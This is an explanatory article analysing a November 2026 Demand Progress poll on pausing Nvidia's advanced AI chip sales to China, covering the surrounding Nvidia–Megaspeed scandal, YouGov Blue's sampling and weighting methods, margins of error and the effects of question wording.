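# The November 2026 Demand Progress poll on AI and chip sales to China

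## The poll and the events around it

In November 2026, Demand Progress Education Fund, a progressive advocacy group in Washington, commissioned a poll of 1,000 US voters about artificial intelligence, the chipmaker Nvidia and the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The polling firm YouGov Blue conducted it online from 13 to 17 November. Of those polled, 64% supported pausing chip sales to China during an investigation, and 72% wanted the government to set safety rules for AI. At least 42% said their views on AI, data centers or big tech had affected their vote in that month's midterm elections.

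The sponsor released the results on 23 November, and the progressive news site Common Dreams carried its press release as *New Poll* (2026). The release led with the chip sales, followed by support for investigating Nvidia, its chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump. A scandal involving all three had broken only days before the interviews began, and the answers are hard to interpret without knowing about it.

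### The sponsor and the pollster

David Segal, then a Rhode Island state lawmaker, and the technologist Aaron Swartz started Demand Progress in late 2010 with an online petition against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that opponents regarded as internet censorship. By its own account, the group went on to fight surveillance bills, campaign for net neutrality (rules that make internet providers treat all traffic alike) and help inform the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It claims more than 1.5 million affiliated activists. It divides its current work into democracy and liberty, corporate power, and foreign policy, where it mostly opposes American involvement in wars.

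Two sister organisations use the name Demand Progress. Demand Progress Education Fund, which sponsored the poll, is a 501(c)(3) charity. Demand Progress Action is a 501(c)(4) social welfare group, whose donors get no tax deduction. The fund's entry on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, *Demand Progress Education Fund*, gives its mission as educating the public and the media about "the perils of concentrated wealth and corporate power", among other things. Demand Progress Action has published a list of its larger donors for 2022: the Omidyar Network gave $445,000, Democracy Fund Voice and Way to Win gave $250,000 each, and the Open Society Policy Center gave $240,000. Nothing in the list suggests a commercial stake in chip exports, but it is four years old and does not cover the fund that paid for the poll.

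Demand Progress did have a political stake in the issue. In October 2025 Trump said he would discuss selling Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of AI chips, with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Demand Progress responded the same day with *Trump Threatens to Sell America's AI Advantage to China* (2025), in which its policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, called the idea "a bad deal for Americans" and said it had to be stopped. The argument was partly about national security, which is slightly surprising from an organisation that campaigns against militarism, but mostly about money, since Nvidia had given to Trump's inauguration and to the new White House ballroom. Demand Progress had therefore connected chip sales to China with corporate influence over the president a year before the poll, and the connection appeared again in the November questionnaire.

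Demand Progress had used polls this way before. In December 2025, when it was trying to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws, it published a survey under a headline that told Democratic leaders in Congress what voters wanted from them (Demand Progress' *Poll*, 2025). Tavern Research interviewed 2,257 likely voters for the survey. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025), 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted those leaders to work against the Republican plan, and no more than 18% of voters in any party group trusted AI companies to put enough weight on safety. Two days after the Nvidia release, Demand Progress published another poll, on funding for the war in Iran. Advocacy groups often use polls this way, and the numbers aren't wrong for that reason, but a group with a position chose which questions to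 ask and which answers to put in the headline.

YouGov Blue is a unit of YouGov, the international survey company, and draws its respondents from the people who have signed up to take YouGov's surveys. YouGov says the unit serves Democratic and progressive clients, including think tanks, unions, interest groups and candidates. It can write the questionnaire, draw the sample, weight the answers and match respondents to voter files, the public records of who is registered and who turned out. It also sells message testing, which shows clients which wording of an argument works best. It is a normal commercial pollster with partisan clients, so the exact wording of each question deserves more attention than the firm's name.

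### AI chips and the limits on selling them to China

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Training a large AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic. The computer runs text or images through the model, measures how wrong the output is, slightly adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, and repeats. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips wired together, and they need the same kind of chip to run the finished model for users. An ordinary processor could do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly to be useful.

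Developers with more of these chips can therefore train bigger models and run more experiments, which is the main argument for restricting the chips. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also struggles to produce chips in volume. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. On those figures, imported chips are by far the quickest way for Chinese developers to catch up in computing power. US officials worry about military uses as well as commercial rivalry.

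The US limits chip sales to China through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government license for them. The Biden administration first restricted advanced AI chips for China in 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. In response, Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that fell just within the rules. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. It said this was partly because China had eased its own limits on exports of rare-earth magnets, which American defence and car companies need. Also in July, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for denying advanced computing to foreign adversaries.

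In December 2025 the administration began reviewing sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip that improves on Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith testified that Huawei's newest product still lagged behind even the H100. Earlier that month the Justice Department had announced that it had broken up a smuggling ring that exported at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The department called these chips "the building blocks of AI superiority", according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Rep. Amo published. The administration approved the exports anyway. The news came out just before a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the danger of Chinese AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China*. On 21 January 2026 the committee backed a bipartisan bill that would let Congress review such sales the way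 it reviews arms sales, and would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026)).

In May 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of up to about 750,000, but no chips had been delivered. One of Reuters' sources said the Chinese companies had backed away after guidance from Beijing, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told a Senate hearing that China's government was not yet letting them buy.

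A chip sales pause would stop licensed sales, but as late as May the licensed H200 trade had not actually begun. The widely reported scandal in November instead involved restricted chips that might have reached China through a third country without a license.

### From the midterms to Huang's return

The midterms took place on 3 November. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports that Democrats won Congress and that voters approved limits on data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. AI was already a political subject when the Nvidia story broke a few days later.

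That story centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted some of them to China. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation and passed the matter to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. A Senate letter of 11 November cited reporting that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips since June 2024. Both points are in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Three weeks later, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren put the total at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. The two totals are hard to reconcile because the periods overlap so much. Neither is evidence of smuggling, since a Singapore company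 may buy chips for data centres outside China. IBTimes UK's *I Want the Total Truth* notes that the senators' letter did not establish that anyone had illegally diverted the chips.

The story became a crisis for Nvidia because of a personal connection. On 8 November Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife, after reports linked him to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia After Huang* pointed out that those suspicions were unproven when Huang left the company. Huang has since told the Senate Banking Committee that he shared no sensitive company information with her and does not believe she was an intelligence asset. He also said that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted processors to customers it expected to send them to China. He conceded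 that smugglers get computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on the day of the apology and said it had no reason to think anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Two days later it announced that the independent directors had hired outside lawyers. On 12 November the company announced that Huang was leaving as president, chief executive and director, and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would fill in. The shares fell more than 14% that morning before recovering part of the loss.

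Sources disagree about whether Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive or was fired. Nvidia's announcement says that he "has resigned". The company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), says that the board accepted his resignation on 11 November. Neither document gives a reason. A later Wall Street Journal story, which Mint republished, says that the board fired him, and Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks* refers to an "ouster". Both accounts could be true in substance, since boards often let an executive resign rather than be dismissed, but the filing is the formal record and it supports "resigned".

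YouGov Blue began interviewing the next day, Friday 13 November, amid news critical of Nvidia and the Trump administration. That day, ten advocacy groups, including Indivisible and the American Federation of Teachers, published a letter urging Democrats in Congress to investigate Nvidia and Trump. According to Common Dreams' *Diverse Coalition Pushes Democrats to Aggressively Probe Nvidia, Trump, and Lutnick*, the letter linked the suspected spy, the alleged smuggling, the halted Commerce investigation and Nvidia's $25 million for the ballroom. Wyden and Representative Richard Neal had just announced their own inquiry into the administration's handling of chip exports, and CNN reported that some of Trump's advisers were discussing whether Lutnick should lose his job. Nvidia was due to report its quarterly results on 17 November, the last day of interviews.

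These events probably affected the answers. A voter who had never thought about export licenses could easily have come to suspect Nvidia's sales to China within a week. The scandal may have hardened existing opinion or caused a temporary spike, and one poll taken over five days can't show which. Politicians were also moving toward tighter limits. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who had long wanted them, said that the affair "gives us more momentum". The administration also released a chip export rule, effective immediately, that makes it harder for Chinese companies to use computing power in Southeast Asia, as Hindustan Times reported.

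On Monday 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang. The company said it had consulted US officials and concluded that his return posed no national security risk. Trump phoned the business channel CNBC to take credit. Asked whether he had promised the board that Huang would not be prosecuted, Trump said he hadn't used that word but had given "enough assurance", according to Common Dreams' *This Is What a Rigged System Looks Like* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day. Democrats called the intervention corrupt, pointing to the ballroom money and to Trump's own Nvidia stock, which was worth $83 million at one point in October, according to the Journal. The White House says that independent institutions manage those investments and that neither Trump nor his family can direct them.

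Demand Progress Education Fund issued its press release the same day, but the last interviews had ended six days earlier. At that time, Huang was a former chief executive, Kress was running the company, and the public did not yet know that Trump had pressed the board to take Huang back. The poll therefore did not measure opinion of Huang's return or Trump's part in it, though someone reading it that afternoon could easily have thought it did.

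## How the survey was done and how precise it is

Demand Progress Education Fund has disclosed little about the method beyond the sample size, the dates and a margin of error of plus or minus 3.7 points. Readers have to infer from YouGov's usual practice how YouGov Blue chose the 1,000 voters, how it weighted their answers, and whether "voters" meant registered voters or people who said they had voted. YouGov describes that practice in some detail, and several other clients have published technical notes for similar surveys.

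### From panel to sample

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which is a pool of volunteers. Any adult can join, according to YouGov's *Methodology*. YouGov recruits members through advertising and partner websites. They fill in a profile and earn points that they can exchange for small sums of money. YouGov decides whom to invite to each survey, so activists can't flood a poll about Nvidia by passing a link around. Most YouGov surveys take less than 20 minutes and run for one to five days.

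In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so statistical theory can connect the sample to the population. Nobody knows the chance that a given voter would have joined YouGov's panel. The firm usually deals with this by sample matching, which YouGov (2026) explains. The firm starts with a large dataset that stands in for the population, typically the Census Bureau's American Community Survey with estimates of voting behaviour added, and draws a random sample of records from it. It usually can't contact the people behind those records, so for each one it looks for the most similar panel member. A computer scores how much the two differ on each characteristic, counts some characteristics more than others, and adds up the scores. The panel member with the lowest total stands in for the person in the data.

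YouGov usually interviews more people than it needs and keeps the best matches. The McCourtney Institute for Democracy's *Survey transparency disclosures* (2026), which cover a YouGov poll for Penn State, put the surplus at about 15%. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo's *National Survey of American Adults* (2026) reports that YouGov cut 1,092 interviews to 1,000 for a UMass Lowell poll in March.

Weighting then corrects the differences that remain. If a sample has too many graduates, each graduate counts as slightly less than one person. In the Penn State poll, 37.1% of respondents had a degree before weighting and 33.6% after it, so a graduate counted on average as about nine-tenths of a respondent. YouGov adjusts for many characteristics at once. It combines the respondents with the population data and fits a logistic regression, a standard model for either-or outcomes, to estimate how likely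 a record with given characteristics is to come from the population data. It sorts the records into ten groups by that estimate and weights the respondents so that each group's share of the sample matches its share of the population. It may then adjust the weights for gender, race, education, age or past vote, and it trims very large weights so that no respondent counts for too much.

The published survey most similar to the Demand Progress poll is one that YouGov ran in December 2025, with questions from the American Civil Liberties Union. The ACLU's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) covers 1,016 registered voters and has the same 3.7-point margin of error. (An omnibus is a regular survey on which clients buy space for their questions.) The Demand Progress poll may have run on the same product, but the matching margin is weak evidence, because weighted surveys of about a thousand people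 often have a margin near 3.7 points. Echelon Insights, a different firm, reported the same margin for 1,051 voters in its *November 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025). The Demand Progress poll's round sample size of 1,000 also looks more like a sample that YouGov had matched down to a target, unless Demand Progress rounded the number.

If YouGov Blue weighted this poll as it weighted the omnibus, it adjusted for gender, age, race, education, region, party identification and votes in the last two presidential elections. Adjusting for party and past votes would address the suspicion that a pollster with progressive clients has too many Democrats in its samples.

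### The arithmetic of 3.7 points

Suppose YouGov had drawn 1,000 voters purely at random and all of them had answered. For a result near 50%, about 95 out of 100 such samples would come within 3.1 points of the true figure, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) is 0.031. Weighting makes the real margin larger. When some respondents count as three people and others as a third of one, the result leans on fewer people and moves around more from sample to sample. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance, and it enters the formula like this, where *p* is the result as a proportion and *n* is the number of interviews:

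margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The published margin of error implies a design effect of (3.7 / 3.099)², or about 1.43. Because 3.7 is rounded, the design effect could be anywhere from about 1.39 to 1.46. The 1,000 interviews gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 700.

The ACLU document lets a reader run the same calculation forwards. Its weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the design effect is 1 + 0.68², or 1.46, and the margin for 1,016 people comes to 3.7. (The formula printed in the document actually gives 3.8, because it rounds 1.96 × 0.5 up to 1.)

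Sampling error is a small problem for the main results. The 64% who supported pausing chip sales could be roughly 60% to 68%, which is still a majority, and the 42% who said that AI, data centers or big tech had affected their vote could be roughly 38% to 46%, which is still a minority.

Results for subgroups are much less certain. In a poll of this size, each party's voters make up about a third of the sample. For example, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, polled 1,023 likely voters, and its *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) lists 371 Democrats, 337 Republicans and 314 independents. With a design effect of 1.43, a group of 330 has a margin of error of about 6.4 points. Because both groups' results are uncertain, a gap between Democrats and Republicans has to reach about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Results for smaller groups, such as young Republicans,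 would be so imprecise that they'd be almost useless.

A design effect of 1.43 is ordinary. The margin of error in *National Survey of Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2025), an October 2025 poll, implies a lower one. YouGov's *Focus of Political Parties* (2026), a poll for its own website, had a higher one, as did a January survey on AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling.

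| Survey | Interviews | Margin (points) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, November 2026 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.43 (implied) |
| ACLU, December 2025 | 1,016 | 3.7 | 1.46 |
| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, October 2025 | 1,000 | 3.47 | 1.25 (implied) |
| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, March 2026 | 1,000 | 4.05 | 1.71 (implied) |
| YouGov, March 2026 | 1,088 | 4 | 1.84 |
| AmeriSpeak, January | 1,144 | 3.9 | 1.81 |

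The AmeriSpeak survey recruited people at random and has the most interviews in the table, but its margin of error is wider than the Demand Progress poll's. A small margin of error is therefore a poor guide to which survey is more trustworthy.

### Errors outside the margin

The formula treats the weighted sample as if it were random. For an opt-in panel, this depends mainly on what YouGov calls ignorability, the assumption that people who joined the panel would answer the same way, on average, as people with the same matching characteristics who didn't join. YouGov thinks this is usually plausible because it matches on so many characteristics.

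The assumption that panel members resemble other voters with the same demographics is harder to make in a poll about AI. YouGov says it cannot match on computer use, for example, because every panel member has some experience with computers. People who answer online surveys for points may follow technology news more closely than other voters of the same age, education and party. That could make them friendlier to AI, or it could mean that more of them had heard about Nvidia and Megaspeed. The direction of any bias is unclear, and the 3.7-point margin of error would not reflect it.

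A Pew Research Center study published in 2023 put the same questions to six online samples, three from opt-in sources and three from panels recruited at randomly chosen addresses, and compared the weighted answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the randomly recruited ones by 2.6. The opt-in errors were especially large for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, and Pew attributed much of the error to people who made false claims about themselves. The benchmarks were mostly facts about people's lives, so the 5.8 points can't simply be added to the margin of error on a question about chip sales, but the results suggest that the real uncertainty is larger than 3.7 points.

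YouGov's opt-in panel has a better record than most. When Pew tested nine opt-in samples in 2016, YouGov's was the most accurate. The McCourtney Institute for Democracy maintains that the usual formula, with the design effect included, gives an accurate margin of error for YouGov samples even though they aren't random. It cites a 2013 paper by Stephen Ansolabehere and Douglas Rivers, but this support is not fully independent because Rivers was YouGov's chief scientist. YouGov's *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world* cites the company's election forecasts as validation. Those forecasts are real evidence because they can be checked against results, but they only partly validate issue polls, since past votes predict future votes far better than they predict opinions on export licenses.

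Polls that recruit people at random also miss most of the people they approach. About a quarter of the households that AmeriSpeak approached joined its panel, and 31% of the members invited to the January survey completed it, for an overall response rate of 7.7%. YouGov says telephone polls typically have response rates below 10%. With so few responses, these pollsters too have to assume that weighting makes up for the missing people. Random recruitment still did better in Pew's test, and ABC News requires a probability sample for nearly all the polls it reports.

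Some respondents click through without reading. YouGov removes people who finish too quickly, contradict themselves or give the same answer to question after question. In its chip poll, AIPI also weighted respondents by whether they had passed attention checks. These methods catch the obvious cases but probably miss people who skim a long question and agree with it.

Respondents may also claim to have voted when they didn't, which affects the midterm questions. YouGov Blue can compare its panel with voter files, but it is unknown whether it did so for this poll.

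The wording of a question can easily affect a poll's results more than the sampling does. In the ACLU survey, for example, one question asked how strongly people would support or oppose the government releasing unedited videos of US military strikes on boats near Venezuela. In response, 63% supported release and 26% chose "neither". The next question asked the same people to choose between two statements. One said that Americans have a right to know more about their government, which should release the videos. The other said that the government should keep them secret and "block access for the American people". Support for release rose to 84%. This 21-point increase, more than five times the margin of error, came from dropping the middle option and attaching a popular principle to one side.

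### The sponsor's influence, and a poll that readers can check

A sponsor normally has no say over which individuals answer a YouGov survey or what they answer. It does choose the topic, and it can influence the wording and order of the questions, though the pollster may push back. YouGov also lets clients decide whether and how to publish their results. Unpublished questions are normal in polling, and YouGov notes that its own March poll had 73 further questions that it did not report.

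Two polls from the same week in November 2025 show how much latitude this gives a sponsor. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters, and its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reported that 75% wanted a single national policy on AI development. Tavern Research's poll for Demand Progress, conducted at the same time, offered a choice between one national standard that states could not go beyond and a national minimum that states could add to. It found that 34% chose the single standard and 53% chose the minimum. Both findings can be true, since many voters might like a national policy and still want their state to be free to do more. Each sponsor published the result that supported its position on state AI laws.

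Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) gives the wording of every question in the Tavern poll, the results by party, and the number of people who answered the later questions. Readers can therefore check the press release against the toplines, which do not support part of it.

According to the release, 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose the bill against state AI laws. That figure comes from question 8, which Tavern asked only the 747 people who had described themselves as Democrats. The results still have a column for independents, presumably because Tavern sorted people by a second measure, such as party registration. These "independents" are therefore people who call themselves Democrats. Comparing the rounded percentages in the columns with the totals suggests that there were only about 50 to 130 of them, which means a margin of error between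 10 and 16 points. The same problem affects question 12, in which 62% of independents wanted those leaders to work to block the Republican plan. Common Dreams reported that number as the view of independents in general, and readers of the release could not have known otherwise.

The better figure for independents comes from Question 7, which went to the whole sample. In that question, 49% of independents said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported such a bill. Demand Progress's release used a figure of 68% from Question 9, which went only to self-described Democrats. Question 9 told them that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, then asked how they would react to a Democratic member who supported it. The 68% is the share of "independents" in that group who said they would be less likely to support the member. Independents did lean toward Demand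 Progress's position, but by much less than it claimed.

The toplines show that the number of people answering fell from 2,257 at the start to 1,468 by the last question, probably because many gave up, so the advertised margin of 2.4 points is too small for the later results. They also include a less convenient finding that the release left out. When Tavern asked about government regulation of business in general, 45% worried about too much of it and 44% about too little. For AI, 68% worried about too little and 21% about too much. The contrast arguably makes the AI result more striking, since these voters weren't in favour of regulating everything.

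Searches in early December 2026 found no equivalent toplines for the Nvidia poll, though Demand Progress may have posted them somewhere less visible. Some advocacy groups do publish them. When AIPI (2026) announced its June poll on chip exports, it linked to both toplines and crosstabs. ABC News asks for a detailed account of the method, the full questionnaire and complete results before it will consider using a survey. Without such documents, outsiders cannot check whether YouGov Blue asked about the scandal or chip sales first, or how many respondents each party's figures are based on. Given what happened with the independents in 2025, the party sample sizes are worth checking before anyone quotes a party breakdown from this poll.

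## Pausing chip sales to China: the questions and answers

YouGov Blue asked at least five questions about Nvidia and its chips, and each time a large majority chose the answer closest to Demand Progress' position. Four of the questions offered an opposing answer, and the majority's answer led by at least 49 points on each. The New Republic's *Investigating Nvidia Just Shot Way Up on Dems’ Priority List* reported three of the results, and a story by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, gave most of the other figures. The answer options in the table below are paraphrased because the questionnaire was unavailable.

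| Subject | Majority answer | Opposing answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China during an investigation | 64%: support the pause | 15%: it would cost a US company billions before anyone proves wrongdoing | 22% |
| Investigating whether Nvidia chips reached China | 73%: the federal government should investigate | 12%: Nvidia should investigate itself first | 15% |
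| The argument that chip sales could help China's military | 70%: very or somewhat convincing | not reported | not reported |
| Nvidia and the AI race between the US and China | nearly two-thirds: Nvidia has a financial interest in a fast race | 9%: Nvidia merely meets demand | about a quarter |
| Nvidia's share of the chip market | 65%: it controls too much, which puts the US at risk | 14%: its dominance keeps America ahead | 22% |

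Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding, and "about a quarter" is the share left after the other two answers. According to the press release as carried by Common Dreams, respondents also broadly supported government investigations of Huang and Trump. Searches in early December 2026 found no percentages on investigating either man, and no breakdown by party for any of the chip questions.

### Choosing between two statements

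Except for the one about China's military, these questions were forced-choice. Respondents read two opposing statements and picked the one closer to their own view, or said they were not sure. Demand Progress had already used this format in its 2025 AI poll, with the prompt "Which comes closer to your view". Pollsters like the format because respondents can't simply agree with whatever they are shown. When asked whether they agree with a single statement, some people will say yes to almost anything, out of politeness or to finish sooner.

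The drawback is that the result depends on both statements. A voter might want chip sales to continue because the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and not care how much money Nvidia makes. Neither side of the pause question fits this voter. They might choose the objection about Nvidia's losses because it leads to the policy they want, choose the pause because the objection sounds weak, or say they aren't sure. A sponsor can therefore make opposition look smaller by giving the other side a poor argument.

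Wording matters most when people have no settled opinion. Morris (2025), in *Two new polls show learning about Trump's policies moves public opinion*, discusses what pollsters call non-attitudes, which are answers people form on the spot because someone has asked them. Chip exports are a likely subject for such answers. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) describes an April survey of 2,000 adults in which 45% were not familiar with Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and another 25% viewed him neither favourably nor unfavourably. About seven in ten Americans therefore had no opinion of him half a year before the scandal, and it is unlikely that many more had one about export licenses.

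The size of wording effects varies a lot. Responses to the ACLU's two questions on military videos differed by 21 points. A closer parallel is a Pew Research Center poll from January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. It found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. People already knew that wars kill soldiers, but the longer question made them weigh it.

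At the other extreme, Morris's *New poll: Democrats lead the 2026 House generic ballot* (2025) reports an experiment in which some respondents were told that Republicans controlled Congress before saying how they would vote for the House. Democrats led by 7 points in that group and by 5 points among the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most voters already know which party they prefer, so one extra fact changes few answers. Opinions about selling chips to China are probably much easier to change.

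### The pause

A temporary pause during an investigation is one of the mildest restrictions a pollster could propose. It is supposed to end, and mentioning an investigation gives respondents a reason to support it by implying that there is something to investigate. A voter who thinks Nvidia should normally be free to sell to China could support a pause without contradiction. The 64% therefore probably includes people who would oppose a lasting ban, though how many is unknown.

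The statement opposing the pause was about Nvidia's money. It made one respectable argument, that a company would suffer before anyone had proved wrongdoing, and many Americans care about due process. But people who want to sell chips to China usually claim that the sales would help the United States. Although American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, wants a complete ban, its survey fairly presented the case for sales, saying that American companies would lead the Chinese market and the country would gain a strategic advantage. YouGov Blue's pause question didn't offer respondents that argument. They also answered within days of Huang's departure, when few of them probably felt protective of Nvidia.

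Both features probably pushed answers toward the pause, and a question from June suggests how. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports that 64% of likely voters thought restricting sales of advanced AI chips and technology "when needed to protect U.S. national security" should be a higher priority than helping American companies sell more and compete in global markets. The same share supported the pause in November. However, 25% chose the commercial side in June and 11% were not sure, while in November 15% objected and 22% were not sure. The questions differ enough that this could be a coincidence, but we would expect the same pattern if the November objection was so unappealing that some natural opponents of a pause said they weren't sure. If so, the wording inflated the lead more than it inflated the 64%.

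One result from the same poll counts against this explanation. In the question on Nvidia's market share, the opposing statement included a national benefit, that Nvidia's dominance keeps America ahead, and only 14% chose it. A patriotic argument might not have raised support for chip sales much either, though the comparison is imperfect because someone can want Nvidia to sell to China and still dislike monopolies. The evidence suggests that a stronger opposing statement would have cut the pause's lead, perhaps by a lot, without erasing it.

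It is also unclear which sales respondents thought the pause would stop. The New Republic describes the proposal as a pause in sales of advanced chips to buyers in China, which would not have covered Megaspeed's purchases from Singapore. Voters angry about Megaspeed and voters who wanted to keep H200s out of China would have given the same answer despite their different aims.

### Investigating Nvidia, Huang and Trump

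The federal investigation was the most popular proposal, and it also had the least attractive alternative, which was to let the company investigate itself. By 13 November, Nvidia's board had already opened an investigation and the Justice Department had the Megaspeed case. A pollster could have asked whether that was enough or whether Congress should start its own inquiry. That would have been a harder question, but the answer would have been more useful to Congress.

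Members of Congress were an obvious audience for the poll. Colin McGlynn, Demand Progress' AI policy adviser, told The New Republic that congressional Democrats had given Nvidia much less attention than Meta, Palantir and OpenAI. The 73% suggests that voters wouldn't mind if Democrats gave Nvidia more attention, but it doesn't measure how much voters care. Morris's *Poll: Trump hits a new low* (2026) reports a national survey from the same month in which 60% wanted the new Congress to prioritize lowering prices and the cost of living. Oversight was among the next choices.

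The missing figures for Huang and Trump matter because support for the three investigations was probably not equal. Other polls allow a rough guess. YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) is based on interviews from 13 to 16 November, almost the same days. It found that 54% thought the affair had compromised US national security and 17% thought it had not. Most of the 54% would presumably want the government to investigate, and some of those who weren't sure might too, so a majority for investigating Huang is plausible.

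Opinions of Trump divide much more by party. In Morris's November survey, 57% of Americans wanted Congress mostly to oversee and investigate the Trump administration, and 30% wanted it mostly to support the president's agenda. According to YouGov's *Most Americans want at least some congressional effort* (2026), most Republicans said Congress should spend no effort at all on investigating the administration. Given these figures, a majority probably supported investigating Trump over Nvidia, but it was probably smaller than 73% and included few Republicans. The release's subheading describes all three investigations as having "Broad Support", so its readers could not see such a difference.

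### The military argument, the AI race and Nvidia's size

Calling the military argument convincing is easier than choosing a policy. "Very or somewhat convincing" is also an easy standard to meet, since the same person can find both an argument and the reply to it somewhat convincing. The reported results include no rating for any argument in favour of sales.

A University of Maryland survey about lethal autonomous weapons used a fuller method, in which respondents rated arguments on both sides before making a final choice. The arguments for banning the weapons did better, with ratings between 74% and 81%. Final support for the US working toward a treaty was 74%, at the bottom of that range. The November poll has a similar gap between argument and policy, with 70% for the military argument and 64% for the pause.

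A reason that most people find convincing by itself may be the main reason for far fewer of them. In a survey that YouGov conducted in May, American Compass gave people who opposed at least some chip exports three reasons for restricting them and asked which was the most compelling. Among those who wanted to ban all exports, 44% chose the danger of powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 21% said that none of the three was a good argument. Among those who would ban only the most advanced chips, the figures were 26% and 27%.

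Americans were worried about China's military before the scandal. In the same May survey, American Compass asked whether China's private companies were separate from its military, or whether the Communist Party controlled both, so that helping one could help the other. Respondents chose the second view by 70% to 30%, with majorities in every party, from 64% of Democrats to 76% of Republicans. The match with November's 70% is partly coincidence, because the May question had no "not sure" option and was about Chinese companies in general.

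A different problem with the question about the AI race is that both of its statements can be true. Nvidia does meet demand for chips and, like most suppliers, it benefits from more demand, including when developers in two countries race to buy its product. Someone could agree that Nvidia profits from a race and still want the US to win it. About half of the respondents in American Compass' survey called winning the AI race at least somewhat important, while a quarter preferred the answer that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress. Demand Progress had also appealed to the race in October 2025 by speaking of "America's AI advantage". The near two-thirds result is good evidence that voters are cynical about Nvidia's motives, but it isn't evidence that they want a slower race.

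The majority statement on Nvidia's size seems to have combined the claim that the company controls too much of the market with the claim that this puts the country at risk. Voters who worried about monopoly prices but saw no danger to national security had to accept both or neither. That week's news was also most likely to affect answers to this question, because voters were judging the company itself. YouGov's *Huang out* found that Nvidia's brand image had suffered after the reports about Huang's affair. Someone who had just begun to dislike Nvidia would be unlikely to choose the statement that praised its dominance.

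### What voters said before the scandal

The AI Policy Institute's June poll is the obvious comparison, because it came out with the same 64%. The institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, did all its interviews on a single day, 18 June. Before it asked about priorities, it described three bills in Congress:

| Bill | What it would do | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
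| AI OVERWATCH Act | strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips and technologies to "countries of concern" | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| MATCH Act | make companies in allied nations follow US rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Chip Security Act | make exporters of advanced AI chips add checks and report signs of diversion to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | 24% |

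The institute described each bill's purpose in a sentence and gave no argument against it, so these are close to best-case figures. Even so, more than a fifth of voters had no opinion. The question order also matters, because respondents had read about banned users, countries of concern and China, and had just answered a question about keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, before they chose between restricting sales and helping American companies.

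The priority question was mildly worded. It didn't mention China, and it asked about restricting sales "when needed", which is hard to object to. AIPI's press release described the choice as one between restricting sales when national security requires it and maximizing exports. That slightly overstated the second option, which referred only to "helping American companies sell more technology and compete in global markets", so the 25% who chose it had not asked for as many exports as possible.

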